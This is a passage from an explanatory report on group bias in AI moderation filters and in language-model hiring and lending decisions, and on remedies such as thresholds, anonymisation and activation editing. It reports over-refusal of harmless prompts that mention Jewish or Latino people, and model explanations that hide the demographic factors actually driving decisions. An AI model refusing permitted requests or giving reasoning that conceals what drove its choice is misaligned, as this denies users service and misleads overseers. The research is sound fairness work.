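Every service missed more implied hostility than open hostility. The errors also varied by group. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection, 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts were about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of those it flagged were harmless. Across the board, the services were more likely to miss hostility towards disabled, Asian and Latino people.

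These differences could arise because texts about some groups are harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a paired test on the filters, changing only the identity word, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". All five services gave higher hate scores, on average, to the sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly compared with words for White people, which fits the finding that the services miss hostility towards Latino people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias on this test.

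To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers masked parts of each misclassified text and measured how the score changed. They then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. In Microsoft's sample, 27% of the false positives were neutral sentences flagged because of an identity word, compared with 6% in Perspective's. Implied hostility accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives, depending on the service. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" also led the services to miss hateful texts. For the same reason, a guardrail could miss a stereotype that a hiring assistant surrounds with praise.

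Some of the labels appear to have been wrong, since the researchers judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful after all. The tests date from 2024, and the services may have changed since. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and its makers offer no direct help with migration, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A company that replaces it will need to measure the new filter's errors for each group from scratch.

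### The same sentence about different groups

General-purpose language models used as filters make uneven errors too. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models from Chinese companies on 421 sentence templates. They filled each template with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group g, they calculated the excess error

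Δ_g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups),

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. This extends the paired test to seven groups.

All four models averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It made a similar distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women.

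Wang and Song tried to make the policy clearer by adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess error for women fell to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Deployers should therefore test a filter's policy on groups the policy leaves out as well as those it names.

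The same method weakened some of the evidence of over-blocking. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. Blocking reclaimed slurs still silences people, but it doesn't show that the model reacts to every mention of Black people.

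The two studies' findings differ on women. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the commercial moderation services were more accurate for women than for most other groups. The studies tested different filters on different texts, so a deployer can't assume that the same groups will be disadvantaged by every filter.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups. OpenAI's moderation service gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, but gave the same sentences about "woke people" only 0.417. Mistral's averages were 0.970 and 0.943. OpenAI's gap may be deliberate, since being "woke" isn't a conventional protected characteristic. But a company that switched from Mistral to OpenAI and kept the same threshold could block far less hostility towards some groups without changing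 its policy.

### Selective refusal

A model can also decline a request before any filter checks an answer. Such refusals come from the model's training, not from a guardrail, but users experience them in much the same way.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured whether refusals depend on the group that a request targets. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare. They filled each template with 41 different groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sorted the responses into refusals, partial refusals (which comply but add a disclaimer) and full compliance.

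| Attribute | Refused most, across the models | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

In one example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed stereotypes about French people. Refusal rates differed significantly between groups for every combination of model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. For sexual orientation, no group consistently drew the most refusals, but the models complied most often with requests targeting heterosexual people.

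Another 9,600 prompts combined two attributes. When one group had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, as with Mexican men, the refusal rate for the combination was close to the higher of the two.

In tests, turning on Gemini's adjustable safety filter, set to block content that was highly likely to be unsafe, made no significant difference to its mix of responses. A deployer that finds selective refusal therefore can't assume that switching on the supplier's filter will correct it.

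All of these requests should have been refused, so groups with lower refusal rates had weaker protection. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once. Their automatic classifier identified full refusals reliably but often confused partial refusals with compliance, so the refusal rates are stronger evidence than the compliance rates.

The same sensitivity works against the protected group when requests are harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

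Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it produced harmful answers (r = −0.03). On another benchmark, Airavata, a model built for India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Airavata also had the highest rate of harmful answers for any single group, 8.99% for prompts attacking people with mental disabilities.

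The harmless case matters more for the hiring company. If its assistant refuses to assess CVs that mention a synagogue or a Latino professional network, those applicants lose interviews because of a safety measure. The company should include such CVs in its paired tests.

### Filters before and after training

Developers filter training text with tools that resemble output filters, so filtering could remove mentions of a group from both the training data and the model's output. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* examines this possibility using sentences from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

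The four training-data filters were a list of slurs from Hatebase, a list of sexual terms from Shutterstock, and two classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The three guard models were Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The study measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of sentences on which two systems agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The earlier finding that Llama Guard differs from the other two guard models shows in its scores, 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, against 0.60 between those two. The Shutterstock list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so two modern guard models agreed more with a crude word list than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model.

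The next table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged, by the kind of person mentioned.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
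| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The guard models and the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of transgender people and women much more often. The largest gap was for people from Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europe.

The study calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so they don't describe ordinary text. This selection may also explain part of the gaps. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained a term from its sexual vocabulary. The guard models may have been reacting to pornography or escort advertisements more than to the region. The study can't separate these causes without a test that changes only the identity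 word.

In the paper's more direct comparison with human judgement, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged and 91.3% of the content the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised an African-American drag queen as one of a work's most compelling characters.

This result doesn't mean that nine out of ten blocks are mistakes, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also had to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it. They would have kept some sentences advertising call girls, which the deployer of a recruitment product would still want to block.

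### The threshold trade-off

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more biased content at the cost of more false alarms, and those may fall mostly on one group.

Suppose the hiring assistant writes 10,000 assessments, of which 200 are biased. Of the 9,800 harmless ones, 900 mention a minority identity, for example because the applicant led a Muslim students' society. The filter gives these 900 slightly higher scores than the other harmless ones. The numbers in the table are invented.

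| Block at a score of | Biased assessments caught (of 200) | Harmless, identity mentioned, blocked (of 900) | Other harmless assessments blocked (of 8,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 (30%) | 27 (3%) | 89 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 110 (55%) | 108 (12%) | 267 (3%) |
| 0.2 | 160 (80%) | 315 (35%) | 890 (10%) |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 50 more biased assessments. It also blocks more than a third of the fair assessments that mention a minority identity. If a blocked assessment leads to a delay or a lost interview, the filter most harms the people it was supposed to protect. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocks almost none of these fair assessments, but lets 140 biased assessments through.

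A better threshold helps more when the filter is good at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9%, yet it missed 75.4% of hateful texts while flagging only 1.2% of harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Google's filter had an AUC of 65.0%, so changing its threshold would mostly have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

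### Measuring and reducing the errors

A deployer can measure a filter's uneven errors across groups and try to reduce them, so the errors don't justify running a product with no filter. The evidence that these errors can be measured is stronger than the evidence that the remedies work.

Error rates reported by group are the natural starting point, and Al Hasan and Biswas recommend them because averages hide the differences. The company needs enough examples for each group. To estimate a false positive rate of about 10% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

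1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

harmless texts per group. It should also swap identity words in identical sentences, since Wang and Song found that most of the apparent gaps in false positives shrank under that test.

Publishing such figures doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem. Researchers first reported the weaker protection for women in 2021, in an older kind of classifier. It was still present in two of the four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026. The other two had much smaller gaps or no statistically clear gap, so a deployer that tests filters before buying one can choose one that protects groups more equally.

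Indirect evidence supports tuning the filter's threshold on the deployer's own traffic. Amazon's service flagged 7.2% of harmless texts in ToxiGen and 44.2% in HateXplain, so a threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another. The deployer would label a sample of its assistant's real assessments, calculate how often the filter flags harmless texts and misses harmful ones for each group at several thresholds, and choose the threshold with the most acceptable errors. None of these studies followed a company that did this, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A single threshold also can't remove a gap between groups if the filter is worse at separating harmful from harmless texts about one group.

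Human review could restore much of the legitimate speech that was blocked, as the two students' judgements suggest. At a threshold of 0.2 in the invented example, reviewers would have 1,365 assessments to read, which would take about 45 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers would also sometimes disagree. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, because two people who would keep most texts often agree by chance. Hartmann and colleagues warn that reviewers may also trust a filter's score too readily. The company could hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

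Sending only uncertain cases to a person would save time, but it relies on the filter being less confident when it is wrong. Wang and Song found that this held fairly well for GLM and DeepSeek. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash's stated confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so most of them would not have reached a reviewer.

Reviewing blocked items also does not help a group when the filter blocks too little of the hostile content about it. If the filter passes a hostile remark about women but would have blocked the same remark about another group, people reviewing blocked items never see it. The company's checks of passed answers therefore need to include enough answers about each group to reveal the difference.

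## Changing the instructions, the inputs or the model's internal workings

An output filter works on a finished answer, so it can't give an applicant a recommendation that the model never made. Earlier measures can change the recommendation itself. The hiring company can instruct the model to be fair, or it can remove details from the input that reveal an applicant's group. If it holds the model's weights, it can also edit the model's internal activity. Separately, it can adjust the model's scores before they become decisions.

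### Anti-bias instructions

An anti-bias instruction is one or more sentences in the prompt that tell the model to ignore characteristics such as race and gender. It costs almost nothing, and any deployer that can send prompts can use one. Early studies found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether they still worked with more realistic requests.

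They took 111 real CVs from IT workers and varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every request contained one of four instructions:

- A short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A stronger warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, which ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them.
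- A request to check for hidden assumptions and to question any requirement that might exclude protected groups unnecessarily.
- A long statement of fairness principles, which warned that a language model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

In the simple version of the test, four downloadable models showed gaps of about 2 percentage points or less between Black and White candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With the same CVs and instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, and the other three models also became biased. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

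Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the measurable gap. Adding a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction.

Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, although two of the instructions explicitly warned against favouring any group. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gap, but deleting that language left the gap about the same size. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, and the cause remains unclear.

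The study shows that a company can't assume an instruction that works on a short prompt will still work once customers add their own advertisements and company descriptions. It doesn't show how large the gap would be in a finished product, because even its "realistic" prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

### What the model's explanations leave out

The hiring company may not be able to catch this bias by reading the assistant's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender, even where the interview rates clearly differed.

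They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the name or pronouns changed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same military IT career, and Claude listed the government background and the CV's unpolished format as concerns for both. It judged Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected Baker because of those concerns. Either assessment would seem reasonable to a recruiter who had not seen the other.

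*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) proposes an automated search for characteristics that affect a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but that its reasoning seldom mentions. McNemar's test, which compares paired decisions, is used to check whether a characteristic has a statistically significant effect. This test provides the evidence of bias, and the model's explanations show only whether the bias was disclosed.

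Requiring an explanation also doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised CVs from eight demographic groups, with and without asking for two or three sentences of reasoning. With reasoning, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two CVs, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored CVs for a shortlist. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern.

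Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking models to explain their decisions made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, but didn't consistently reduce gender bias. They tested models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

### When an instruction backfires

Telling a model to ignore gender can have almost no effect on its bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in Japanese format under men's and women's names. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10, and candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, reduced this gap by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They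 tried only one wording, so another might work better.

It can also reduce bias in one model and increase it in another. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications from real US records. The applications in each pair had the same applicant finances but different neighbourhoods, one with a large minority population and one mostly White. Both neighbourhoods were in the same metropolitan area and had similar incomes. The gap in the table is the denial rate for the minority neighbourhood minus the rate for the White one, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and racial or ethnic group.

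| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey US lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. A fourth model, from Mistral, had almost no gap with or without instructions.

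The instructions also changed the reasons that the models gave for denials. Each model chose from nine standard reasons, the least informative of which was "Other", which gives an applicant little to dispute. When Qwen denied both versions of an application from Illinois, it cited "Other" for 61.1% of those from Black neighbourhoods and 46.2% of those from White ones. With the instruction to obey lending law, the figures were 68.1% and 41.7%.

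These results may not carry over to a lender's product. Agarwal and colleagues tested small models, left out credit scores because the public records lack them, and didn't use the message format each model was trained on. Using the wrong format may have made the instructions less effective.

A bias score can also improve because the model has stopped making useful decisions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models the same qualifications under Asian, Black, Latino and White names. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if every group always gets the same decision and 50 if two groups are always accepted and two always rejected.

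In the hiring test, telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its bias score from 8.55 to 20.34. Telling it that avoiding bias was "very important" lowered the score to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone. Llama 3.2 3B instead accepted nearly everyone. A company that tests an instruction should therefore check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared instructed models with models that never saw the person's race or gender. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, each written in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender. It measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so a change of 1 multiplies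 the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance from the answer a model gave without seeing race or gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. But the instructions also moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the demographic information. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men until Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, and then it favoured women. Not every shift changes a decision, since a model already confident of "yes" may only become more so.

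All these studies predate the newest models, and some recent models may have little bias to correct. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, even without an anti-bias instruction in the prompt. Switching models may therefore help more than rewording the prompt, but the company has to test either change in its own product.

Instructions are more clearly useful against biased content. The hiring company could instruct the model not to mention applicants' families and check the assessments for violations. That might remove the remark about the mother of small children, but the company would still need a paired test to find out whether her chance of an interview had improved.

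### Removing names

Anonymisation deletes the information from the CV instead of asking the model to ignore it. The hiring company can do this in its own software before sending the CV to the model, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program from OpenAI that finds personal details and replaces them with a placeholder. It found every name in their Japanese CVs. Women's names raised the score by 0.139 points in the statistical model used for this comparison, and removing names reduced that effect by 0.135 points.

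The test almost guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name, and the model received identical text once the program had removed it. The scores still differed in 17% of pairs, which shows how much the models' answers vary even at a temperature of zero. The experiment shows that the name caused the original gap, but not that anonymisation would remove bias from CVs that contain other cues.

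GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which the placeholder replaced the name, so the main result covers only the other four models. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety measures. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid this, though they didn't test one.

### What an anonymous CV still reveals

A CV without a name may still mention a women's football team, a mosque or a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of colleges by adding one line to each anonymised CV. The line named the applicant's alumni technology network, which was from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, on some CVs and from Georgetown or Emory, mostly White institutions of broadly similar standing in the same cities, on others.

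The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. In this test and another with a strict hiring limit, race gaps reached 7.6 points despite anti-bias instructions. A college can also suggest prestige or academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The internal edit described below is stronger evidence, because it reduced the gap using a signal for race learned from other texts.

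Tan and colleagues studied more ordinary details. They wrote a CV for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The qualifications stayed the same, and none of the advertisements required a particular language.

They first asked models to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity. The table gives the F1 scores for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged across groups on a scale from 0 to 100.

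| Details left in the CV | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 13 |
| Languages | 47 | 97 to 99 |
| Languages and activities | 77 | 97 to 99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 86 | 97 to 99 |
| All four | 98 | 97 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while gender became clear only from several weaker clues together. Deleting the most obvious detail may therefore hide one characteristic and leave another visible.

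Results also depended on how the models assessed the CVs. When a model compared each CV with a version that lacked the added section, CVs associated with Chinese men had the best average rank, about 1.3 out of eight groups. Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. When models scored CVs separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. This differs from the pattern Karvonen and Marks found, so a company can't predict which groups its product will favour from a study of different CVs in another country.

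Some of these details might legitimately matter to an employer, since membership of a robotics club, for example, could suggest technical ability. But in a separate test where only the stated languages differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped details, so their results show how sensitive the models are but don't measure how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

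For most jobs, the hiring company could delete hobbies and club memberships with little loss. Languages are harder to delete, because a customer-service job may require Malay. The company could keep the languages the job requires and delete the rest. It could also extract specific facts, such as years of payroll experience, and send the model only those. If another language model does the extraction, the company should test that step for bias too.

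In the mortgage study, a simpler case, the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents in each neighbourhood. A lender could delete that field, which would do more than telling the model to ignore it, though the neighbourhood's income might still be a weaker clue to its minority share.

### Asking a blind copy of the model

Christian and Mazor tried letting a model anonymise requests itself. They gave it a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself, which couldn't see the original conversation. The model could remove race and gender from the request, send it to the copy and read the answer before responding. This method needs only API access.

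When the researchers supplied answers from copies of the models that had received properly redacted prompts, both models mostly followed them. The models' final answers were closer to these blind answers than with any instruction alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

The models were worse at using the tool when they weren't shown an example. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its requests to the copy, but a third of those requests contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

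For a fixed task such as screening CVs, the hiring company would do better to redact every CV itself and use the model's answer to the redacted version. Letting the model decide what to hide makes more sense in an open-ended chatbot, where the company can't know in advance which details will be irrelevant.

### Rewriting image prompts

Image generators provide an early example of software that tries to correct bias by adding information to users' requests. In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 so that prompts such as "a firefighter", which specify neither race nor gender, would produce images of a wider range of people. The company said users were 12 times more likely to report seeing people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Users soon found signs that the system was adding words such as "black" or "female" to their prompts.

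This kind of change addresses bias that shows up across many outputs. A generator that almost never draws a woman as a firefighter produces skewed results, even though a single picture of a male firefighter isn't biased. A filter that checked each picture separately would miss the problem.

Adding variety to every prompt can make some answers wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was inappropriate. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Google began restoring the feature that August.

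A deployer that rewrites prompts therefore needs a rule for when to leave them unchanged. A request for a particular historical group may already imply the people's gender, which a request for "a nurse" leaves open.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Tripathy and Buckmann reversed mortgage decisions by amplifying a racial signal inside a model. Affine concept editing instead sets the signal to the same neutral value for everyone. The method requires access to the model's weights and to its internal activity while it runs, so an API customer can't use it.

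At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks assumed that race corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. They estimated this direction from invented decision scenarios, then tested the edit on real CVs. The procedure has four steps at each layer.

1. **Find the group means.** Average the activations for texts about people in each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.

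2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread σ, and scale the result to a length of 1:

   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

   u = d / ‖d‖

   Dividing by σ stops numbers that always vary widely from dominating the direction. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero.

3. **Find the midpoint.** Measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the halfway point:

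   b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

4. **Shift each new activation.** When the model reads a CV, replace each activation v with

   v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

The last step moves every activation to the midpoint along u. Since u has length 1, v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b, whatever the original value of v·u was.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, both with the same spread, and the group averages were (4, 1) and (0, 1). The direction would be (1, 0), and the midpoint along it would be 2. An activation of (3.5, 7) would become (2, 7), and so would (0.5, 7). The edit removes the difference in the first number but doesn't change the second, which might represent experience.

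Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together by subtracting both corrections at every layer and for every piece of text. If the two directions overlap, the corrections interfere and leave the activations slightly off the midpoints. Information about race could also lie outside the single direction used to correct for it. The company therefore still has to test the edited model's decisions.

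In their tests, the edit always reduced gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college test, even though they had derived the direction from other signals of race. The next table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
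|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the signal to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

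Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. Correcting bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's interview rate. If two equally large groups start 12 points apart and both move to a rate between their original ones, the average can change by at most 6 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient overall. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would need to raise its standard again and then recheck the gap between the groups.

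Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched for a set of directions that encoded race and replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across applicants. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%, and Llama 3.2 3B's by 32% in the admissions test. Directions learned from Gemma's admissions decisions also reduced bias in hiring, but the method could fail when the prompt's format changed or the prompt stated the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better, but it isn't clear why, because they used a different method and larger models.

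Internal edits can also affect behaviours other than the one they target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours in three downloadable models and found them widespread but largely predictable, so a company could identify the most likely ones before making an edit. *DSO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find edits that reduce bias and lets the user choose how much performance to give up in return.

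Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on Black and White candidates and men and women, while Nguyen and Tan also included Asian and Latino names. A company in Singapore would need to find and test directions for its own applicants' groups. The studies measured decisions, so they don't establish that an edited model would write fewer stereotypes.

### Adjusting scores by group

A deployer that can't edit the model may still be able to correct its scores. Suppose the hiring assistant scores CVs out of 100 and recommends everyone who scores at least 70. In a paired test, CVs with group A's names average 72.5, and the same CVs with group B's names average 69.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

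| Minimum score for A | Minimum score for B | A recommended | B recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 60% | 48% |
| 70 | 67 | 60% | 60% |

Lowering group B's threshold by 3 points closes the gap. Adding 3 points to every group B score and keeping the same threshold for both groups would have the same effect. An output filter that treats both groups alike can't close the gap, because it doesn't turn any of group B's rejections into recommendations.

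Calibration is a more detailed correction. The company estimates how often applicants with a given score turn out to be suitable, separately for each group:

p = P(suitable | score, group).

It then applies one threshold to p. If a 67 in group B and a 70 in group A both correspond to a 60% chance of being suitable, the two applicants get the same decision. This method needs reliable records of who was suitable, but an employer usually learns that only about the people it hired. Managers' past ratings may also be biased.

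In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out a method for choosing group-specific thresholds in conventional prediction software. A company can apply it to a language model's scores without access to the model's weights, but must know each applicant's group. In the EU, using ethnicity data to correct bias would have to meet the strict conditions described earlier.

The correction is also only right on average. The assistant may underrate some group B applicants by 10 points and others not at all, and adding 3 points to each of their scores doesn't change their order within the group. The gap may differ between jobs, and a model update can make an old correction wrong.

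The main legal objection to adjusting scores or cut-offs by group is that two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex. Supporters can reply that the scores were already unequal, since the same CV scored 3 points lower under a group B name. US law leaves little room for that argument in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its wording makes no exception for correcting a biased test.

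The hiring company could score every CV under several names from each group and average the results. This would largely cancel out the effect of the name, and the company could treat every applicant the same way without using their real groups. But it would multiply the number of requests, and clues elsewhere in the CV could still affect the score.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Access needed | Kind of bias addressed | Evidence |
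|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | Prompts | Both, in principle | Worked in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points with realistic details |
| Asking for reasons | Prompts | Unequal treatment | No consistent benefit across the 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested |
| Removing names | Inputs | Unequal treatment | Removed nearly all of the name effect in Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, but GPT-4o refused 42% of requests |
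| Removing other clues | Inputs | Unequal treatment | Languages and hobbies reveal group membership, but deleting them may remove relevant information |
| Consulting a blind copy | Prompts and extra requests | Unequal treatment | Removed significant group differences when Christian and Mazor supplied properly redacted answers |
| Rewriting image prompts | Inputs | Skewed range of people across images | OpenAI reported more diverse images, while Google's related tuning overcorrected |
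| Affine concept editing | Weights | Unequal treatment | Gaps below 2.5 points in four models, with some loss of ability and changed interview rates |
| Group-specific thresholds or calibration | Scores and applicants' groups | Unequal treatment | Can close an average gap by design, but faces serious legal obstacles |

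## How customers report biased outputs and what is done next

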